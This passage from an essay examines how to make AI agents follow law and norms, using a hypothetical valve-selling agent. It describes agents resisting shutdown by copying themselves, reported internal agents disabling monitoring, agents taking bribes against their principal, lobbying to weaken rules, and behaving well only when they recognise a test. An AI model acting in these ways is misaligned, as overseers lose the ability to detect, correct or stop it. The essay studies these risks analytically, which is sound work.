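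A developer could train an agent to care about its fund, but Kolt warns that this could set the agent against its principal and make it resist being shut down. Suppose the valve agent keeps 5 percent of the wholesaler's profits and cares only about its own share. The lie is now worth 500 to the agent, and with a 20 percent chance of detection, a fine of just over 2,500 deters it. But if a supplier offers the agent 600 to buy bad valves that will cost the wholesaler 10,000, the agent accepts, because it gains 600 and loses only 500 of its share. If it expects to earn another 50,000 next year, it also has a strong reason to stop the wholesaler from replacing it.

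Human employees create both problems too, and companies cope through audits and dismissals. However, an AI agent might resist shutdown by copying itself to another computer, which an employee resisting dismissal can't do. Arbel and colleagues' reply to Kolt strengthens this second objection, because an agent that wants resources for its goals also needs to keep running to use them.

### Building agents that follow the law

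Penalties of either kind make obeying a law a matter of weighing the penalty against the gain from breaking it. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this leaves out obligation, which is essential to law. If a gunman tells you to hand over your money, you may be *obliged* to do it, but you have no *obligation* to. A theory that explains law entirely through threats can't explain the difference.

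Hart distinguishes between two ways of using a rule. A driver who takes the *external point of view* has noticed that cars usually stop at red lights and that police fine those that don't, so she uses the light to predict what will happen. A driver who takes the *internal point of view* treats the light as a reason to stop, and as grounds for criticising herself and others for driving through it. Both drivers may have perfect records, but on an empty road at night the first no longer has a reason to stop.

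The valve agent that avoids lying only when inspectors are around has the external point of view. An agent with something like the internal one would treat the fact that a description is fraudulent as a reason not to write it, without calculating the expected fine. Hart was writing about people's attitudes, but for a machine we can ask only whether the law works as a reason in its decisions, which leaves open whether it has attitudes. Hart thought a legal system can survive even if many citizens lack the internal point of view and obey only from fear, as long as its officials accept the rules by which they make and apply law.

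In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building such agents. They want an agent to be loyal to its principal only within the law and to refuse illegal instructions. In high-stakes settings such as government, it should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They contrast this agent with an AI henchman, which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. Human officials sometimes refuse or report illegal orders, and a government that replaced them with AI henchmen would lose this protection.

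Older proposals for machines that obey the law required translating statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws and reason about them in plain language. The law would also have to impose duties on agents directly. It could do so without giving them any rights, which avoids the dangers of an agent having its own money.

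The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on anyone detecting violations. The agent refuses to forge a certificate even if no factory would ever check it. The approach also takes effect before the valve bursts, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

But a wholesaler may prefer an agent that will break the law, because it wins contracts that a law-following agent loses. Lawmakers would probably have to require law-following agents and penalise companies that sell or use any other kind. That would bring back liability for companies, and with it the difficulty of finding out what an agent has done. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a rule covering only products would leave out models that a company is still testing. If California is right, OpenAI had protections in its released models and removed them from the models it was testing.

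Legal rules can be vague. In Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a toy car or a bicycle. Careful reading won't settle every such case, so a judge has to choose. An agent will often meet cases like this. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose agents collect data from websites, study patents and write a pitch for investors. Whether they violate the websites' terms of use, infringe a patent or mislead the investors depends on the details.

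One approach is for the agent to predict what a court would decide, but it then needs a rule for acting on its prediction. Suppose it is asked to write 1,000 product descriptions a year, each with a 30 percent chance of being illegal. If it writes every description that is more likely legal than not, about 300 will be illegal. If it refuses whenever the chance of illegality is 1 percent or more, it will get hardly any work done.

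An agent that is unsure whether an act is allowed can often choose an alternative that avoids the question. If it doesn't know whether it may call a batch "certified" when the certificate expired last month, it can write that the certificate expired last month. When no such alternative exists, it should probably ask a human, and be more cautious the worse the possible harm. It should also ignore the chance of getting caught, and use its prediction of how a court would rule to decide whether the act is wrong, rather than to estimate the fine.

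A law-following agent in a dictatorship might report dissidents because the law requires it. O'Keefe and colleagues' focus on core constitutional and criminal law reduces this danger in countries where those laws are decent. But if those laws are unjust, an agent that follows them rigorously makes them more effective, because human officials often enforce bad laws half-heartedly.

Hart argued that a rule can be valid law and still be too evil to obey. A developer could allow for this by letting the agent *refuse* a legal task that it judges seriously wrong, but never letting it break the law to prevent one. Refusing is less dangerous than resisting, because a mistaken refusal usually wastes some of a principal's time, while mistaken sabotage could do far more harm. Some laws punish refusal, though, and then the agent can't both refuse the task and obey the law. In practice, the developer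 would also decide what counts as seriously wrong, which would give a few companies a quiet veto over how governments use their agents.

### When the agent is stronger than the enforcer

Legal penalties give an AI agent little reason to obey the law if it can escape them. It could do so by hiding its violations, by influencing the people who make and apply the rules, or by making itself impossible to stop.

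According to the Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI discovered this autumn that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the valve agent could suppress nine alerts in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to deter it.

Influence is harder to prevent because much of it is legal. Kolt writes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. He expects agents to increasingly help write and enforce the rules that govern them. Suppose a standards body asks for comments on its rules for pressure certificates, and the valve agent sends it a thousand pages of skilful arguments for abolishing them. A law-following agent could do this too, since lobbying is lawful, and then comply with whatever weaker rule resulted. Kolt accepts that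 efforts to make AI systems follow the law will face this problem, because lawmakers didn't write existing law with such actors in mind.

The most severe problem is an agent that can defeat its enforcers, which also undermines the argument for AI rights. In the example above, peace with trade is worth 7 to the AI. If the AI becomes strong enough for a successful attack to be worth 8, trade no longer prevents an attack. Peace also fails if humans no longer have much to offer. If trade with us is worth 1 to the AI instead of 4, peace is worth 4, while an attack is still worth 5.

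The same concern follows from Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which rules have to protect only those whose help is needed to enforce them. At present, human courts, police and customers enforce the rules, so agents have to take human complaints seriously. If agents came to do most of the enforcement, nothing in the model would require the rules to protect people.

The table compares how the three approaches hold up against such an agent.

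| Approach | Agent hides its acts | Agent influences the rules | Nobody can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the company | Works only if victims notice the harm and trace it | Weakens, and the company may welcome the influence | Company pays but can't change the agent |
| Penalise the agent | Weakens as detection falls | Weakens | Fails, because nobody can collect |
| Build in compliance | Works if the training succeeded | Agent obeys whatever the law becomes | Works if the training succeeded, and nobody can fix it if not |

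Compliance by design seems most promising for a powerful agent because no one has to enforce the law at the moment of the violation. But the developer still has to discover that the agent doesn't really follow the law while the agent can still be retrained. A powerful agent that can disable monitoring may prevent that discovery, so a mistake that would be only a nuisance in a weak agent could become permanent.

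For now, most agents run on computers that companies control and can switch off. Enforcers can therefore seek to have an agent shut down as well as penalized, but this only helps if someone notices the need in time. OpenAI says it didn't learn it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

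## Testing whether compliance lasts without punishment

If nobody will be able to enforce the law against a powerful agent, its developer needs to know in advance whether it would obey anyway. A tester has to put the agent in a situation where it could gain by breaking the law and would not be punished. This can distinguish an agent with something like Hart's internal point of view, which accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct, from one that only fears fines.

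### One temptation under four conditions

Suppose a tester offers the valve agent contracts that it can win only by describing an uncertified batch as certified. The agent gets 200 of these contracts in each of four conditions:

- **Sanctions announced:** Factories inspect every delivery and stop buying from a wholesaler for a year if they catch a lie.
- **Sanctions removed:** The factories have stopped inspecting, and the agent knows it.
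- **Known last deal:** Factories still inspect and boycott, but the agent knows that the wholesaler will leave the valve trade after this deal.
- **New setting:** The agent sells fire extinguishers in another country. False certificates are just as wrong there, but nobody inspects.

The last deal tests whether compliance lasts without punishment only if the sanction is lost future business, because a fine payable on delivery would still deter a calculating agent.

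The table shows made-up rates of lying for five kinds of agent.

| Agent | Sanctions announced | Sanctions removed | Known last deal | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates | 2% | 70% | 68% | 71% |
| Calculates, but overlooks that the deal is the last | 2% | 70% | 3% | 71% |
| Has a narrow habit | 2% | 3% | 2% | 64% |
| Has internalised the norm | 2% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Doesn't know the norm or ignores it | 67% | 69% | 66% | 68% |

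The calculating agent lies whenever it benefits from lying. The rate of lying barely changes across conditions for the agent that has internalised the norm. A tester who used only the last-deal condition would also have passed the agent in the second row, which is honest there only because it hasn't noticed that a boycott can no longer hurt it. (GPT-4o Mini may have made this mistake in the gossip experiments.) The agent with a narrow habit doesn't apply what it learned about valves to fire extinguishers.

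If an agent tells no lies in 200 independent trials, its true rate of lying could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, it would lie about 1,500 times in 100,000 such deals a year.

The new setting is the hardest condition to interpret, because people can internalise a norm in more than one way. *How we learn social norms* proposes that a person may absorb the norm into their own values, store it as what the majority does, or keep it as a default for uncertain situations. An agent that values honesty itself should stay honest among dishonest sellers. An agent that follows the majority might start lying as soon as it sees that most of its new competitors lie, and one that treats honesty as a default might lie once it is sure how the new market works. The tester should therefore run this condition at least twice, once with honest competitors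 and once with dishonest ones.

### Why a motive could outlast the sanction

People often follow norms when nobody is watching, which is puzzling if natural selection favours whoever ends up with more resources. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson simulated how the capacity to do this could have evolved.

In their model, individuals decide whether to join in collective work and whether to punish free riders. According to a press release from NIMBioS, the institute where Gavrilets worked, the work could be a struggle against nature, such as hunting or fending off predators, or a conflict with another group. Each individual maximises a utility that can include the norm as well as material payoffs. A simplified version is

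utility = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × v,

where v is the value of following the norm (zero for those who don't) and η, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the individual internalises norms. Individuals inherit η. Selection then depends on what they actually gain or lose, and not on how they feel about it.

Suppose joining a hunt costs a member 4 and v is 6. With nobody watching, the member joins if 6η is more than 4(1 − η), which requires η above 0.4. If staying at home is worth 20 to the member instead of 4, η has to be above 0.77. In the simulations, intermediate levels of internalisation were usually the most common. Individuals at these levels comply in secret when the temptation is small but give in when it is large. A few individuals were unaffected by norms, and a few would follow them at any material cost.

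Internalisation evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only taking part. In the hunt example, a member who joins out of duty ends up 4 worse off than a neighbour who stays at home, so the sense of duty tends to die out. But if three members feel bound to punish and each takes 2 from the neighbour, he is no longer better off staying at home. Once nearly everyone joins, the punishers have little to do, as Boyd and Richerson argued. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* gives a related reason, which is that a group doesn't have to use resources punishing individuals who cooperate from internalised motives.

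That paper also notes that punishers in Gavrilets and Richerson's model can reach every free rider. In its own simulations, half of all actions go unobserved, and agents know how likely they are to be seen. Internalisers never became a majority. Their average share of the population ranged from almost nothing to about a third, and they didn't necessarily cooperate more than others. But they raised cooperation considerably by leading other types of agent to cooperate more. This effect was largest when internalisers made up about 10 percent of the population. They also helped to start periods of high cooperation and made them last longer.

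A marketplace might therefore benefit from a minority of agents with internalised norms. However, the internalisers in these simulations copy the majority, so groups with many of them tended to go to one extreme or the other, and some settled on defection.

Training a language model may not favour internalisation in the same way. If training detects every lie, an agent that has internalised honesty will get the same score as one that correctly calculates when lying would help it. If training misses some lies, the calculating agent will score higher. Gavrilets and Richerson's internalisers had an advantage because their groups did better, but a developer who scores each agent separately removes that advantage.

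Sanctions might also create a motive within one lifetime. *Modelling social norms* describes a later model by Gavrilets in which people's attitudes move towards their own conduct. Leaving out the influence of peers and authorities, the rule is

new attitude = old attitude + α × (conduct − old attitude).

Suppose a seller's attitude toward honesty starts at 0.2, where 1 means full support. If inspections keep the seller fully honest and α is 0.1, the attitude reaches 0.72 after ten rounds. In this model, people who comply out of fear for long enough may keep complying after the inspectors leave.

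### A fine that made parents later

A sanction can also have the opposite effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay behind, but the contract didn't mention any penalty.

Research assistants counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about 2.70 dollars) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the counting continued for another four weeks. The table shows average late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published counts.

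| | Before (weeks 1–4) | Fine (weeks 5–8) | Fine (weeks 9–16) | Fine cancelled (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled in a setting where parents could be sure that the teacher would notice. They stayed at the new level after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. In one, which involves only self-interest, parents didn't know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled their child. The fine led them to believe that the worst outcome was losing 10 shekels. Cancelling it didn't make them fear expulsion again, so they had no reason to be more punctual.

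The other explanation is that the fine changed the norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once the centre charged for it, they could buy as much as they liked. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe this as *crowding out* the parents' internal motives. This explanation fits the increase well, but it fits the last four weeks, when the extra time was free again, less well. To explain those weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

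The fine was small, and "A Fine Is a Price" accepts that a large enough one would have worked. In a French city that also fined late parents, lateness had instead fallen after a year. The French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and could exclude children as a last resort. Parents there could hardly conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen, or that the city was selling extra time.

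Both explanations could apply to an AI agent. A wholesaler that writes "each false certificate incurs a penalty of 500" in its agent's instructions may be telling the agent that it can lie if it pays 500. The four conditions can detect this only if researchers also measure how often the agent lies before anyone mentions a penalty. Researchers can take that measurement only once with parents, but they can start fresh copies of a language model, tell half of them about a penalty and then cancel it, and never mention one to the rest. If the first group then lies more than the second, the cancelled penalty has weakened the norm.

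### Training the motive into a language model

Language models do not reliably sacrifice their own payoff for a norm. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested them in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act morally, especially when doing so reduced their payoff.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to train the motive into a language model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma2-2b-it, which has about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The opponent usually played *tit-for-tat*, copying the model's last move.

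The model was always asked for the action that would earn it the most points, but the training reward differed between versions. A selfish version got its own points as reward. A duty-based version got a penalty of 3 whenever it defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and no reward for points. A welfare-based version got both players' points added together. A mixed version got its own points minus the duty penalty. If the opponent cooperates again, the mixed version therefore gets 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

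The training largely worked. The selfish version learned to defect, and the duty-based version almost never broke its norm. The mixed version, which is closest to what a company would want, learned to pursue points without defecting against cooperators. Models that had first learned to be selfish partly unlearned this behavior when the reward changed.

The researchers tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions, no further training and an opponent that moved at random. The duty-based version still hardly ever defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, though it mostly defected against one that had just defected. The welfare-based version, which had been trained to maximise the players' combined points, cooperated almost every time, even in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1. It had apparently learned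 just to cooperate.

Other checks suggest that some of what the models learned was even more limited. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the selfish model looked moral and the moral ones looked worse, because each kept choosing its usual word. New names avoided this problem, but the order of the actions still mattered. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish models looked more cooperative than the moral ones.

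The team also described a dilemma in ordinary language: the model could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean it alone. This dilemma is close to the new setting in the four-condition test. The models' choices were nearer to random but still leaned towards their training. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the other games are too similar to the training game to show that the moral lesson generalises, and the flatmate result supports this objection.

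The study also doesn't cover the other conditions. The models lost reward for violations only in training, and no prompt mentioned a penalty, so the tests couldn't show whether a model would behave differently once it believed that penalties had ended. No prompt announced a last round either. Both statements would be easy to add to the prompts. The results would be more informative with a current large model, which could reason about what the change meant. A model with 2 billion parameters may have acted honestly or selfishly mostly out of habit.

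### Learning from a simulated society

Tennant and colleagues wrote the moral rewards themselves. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead took the training signal from other models. They argue that humans arrive at shared values by interacting, and that a language model that learns values by reciting text in isolation copes badly with unfamiliar cases and attempts to trick it.

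Researchers built a simulated society, called Sandbox, in which a language model's answers get feedback from its peers, and then trained a model on records of these exchanges. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes the three stages of this training as imitation, self-criticism and realignment. The trained model did better on six alignment benchmarks than models trained by existing methods. The method also doesn't need a separate *reward model*, a network that scores answers during training, so it is easier to use with limited computing power.

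This is social feedback, like the angry customer's email to the valve agent, but it changes the model's parameters, so its effect doesn't depend on an email staying in the context. The peers are also absent when the trained model answers a benchmark question, so in that sense its better answers outlast the sanctions. But giving a good answer about values is much easier than giving up a contract to act on them. Liu and colleagues' benchmarks measure the first sense of internalisation, knowing the norm, much better than the last.

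### Restraining bolts

Another approach is to write the norms in formal logic and make them part of what the agent learns to pursue. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes an authority that attaches such rules to a reinforcement learning agent, which gets extra reward for satisfying them. The authority can define the rules using features of the world that the agent doesn't use. For the valve agent, these features could come from a certificate database that only the regulator can read.

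Rewarding compliance causes a problem with conditional rules. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. The car logically satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians. Suppose it gets 1 point for every second in which it satisfies the rule and 50 points for arriving, which ends the trip. The car can earn more by parking on an empty road for an hour than by completing the trip.

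*Normative* restraining bolts penalise violations instead, so the car gains nothing by waiting. They can also handle obligations that arise only after a violation. For example, a seller must not ship uncertified valves, but if it has shipped some, it must warn the factory. The designer can attach one penalty to shipping the valves and another to failing to warn the factory. But setting these penalties by trial and error is awkward, and the designer must retrain the agent whenever the norms change.

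The newest version treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks the norms in case they conflict. An algorithm then calculates how large each penalty must be. For example, if the agent can gain at most 40 from everything else it does, a penalty above 40 makes a violation unprofitable. The designers can also switch norms on and off. They tested the method on a grid where an agent collected resources, had to avoid dangerous areas and had to reach a market by a deadline, which ranked above avoiding danger. The agent crossed one dangerous area because it couldn't otherwise leave its starting point, then avoided another even though crossing it would have earned more.

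The researchers prove that an agent which learns optimal behaviour will violate the norms as little as possible. None of the language model studies offer such a strong guarantee, but a real agent may not learn optimal behaviour, and the guarantee covers only the environment and violations that the designers have described. For example, a bolt that checks a certificate database does not protect against a forged entry. The agent also still complies because of a penalty, even if that penalty outweighs the gain the designers expected from a violation. If they assumed a gain of 40 and a new market offered 400, the agent might accept the penalty and violate the norm.

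An agent could also avoid situations where a norm applies. The valve agent might stop asking suppliers for certificates, so that it never knowingly calls an uncertified batch certified. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to reinforcement learning agents, proposes a preliminary definition of *norm avoidance* and a partial remedy. A tester should therefore count how often the agent had an opportunity to break the norm, as well as how often it complied.

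### When the agent recognises the test

The main weakness of the four-condition test is that an agent may realise it is being tested. The parents in Haifa saw an ordinary notice on a bulletin board and had no reason to suspect an experiment. A language model that reads "the factories have stopped inspecting" just before it gets a chance to profit by lying has good reason to suspect one.

Suppose the calculating agent from the table would lie in 70 percent of real deals without inspections, but never lies when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of the trials, the tester will see it lie in 14 percent of them, which still looks bad. If it recognises 97 percent, the tester will see it lie in about 2 percent, and it will look like an agent that has internalised the norm. A tester who knew the recognition rate could correct for it by dividing the observed rate of lying by the share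 of trials the agent did not recognise. But at 97 percent recognition, that share is only about 6 of the 200 trials, too few for a reliable estimate.

Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. This doesn't prove that a model would consider whether it was being tested without being asked, or behave better if it thought it was. Still, newer models are likely to be better at recognising tests.

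Testers can make trials more realistic, for instance by letting the agent discover from experience that inspections have stopped. They can also check real work. The wholesaler could pick some of last year's deliveries at random, send the valves to a laboratory and compare the results with what the agent wrote. Because the sales are real, the agent has no test to recognise when it makes them. However, it may behave well throughout if it suspects that such checks happen. The wholesaler also can't safely remove the sanctions from a market where people rely on the valves.
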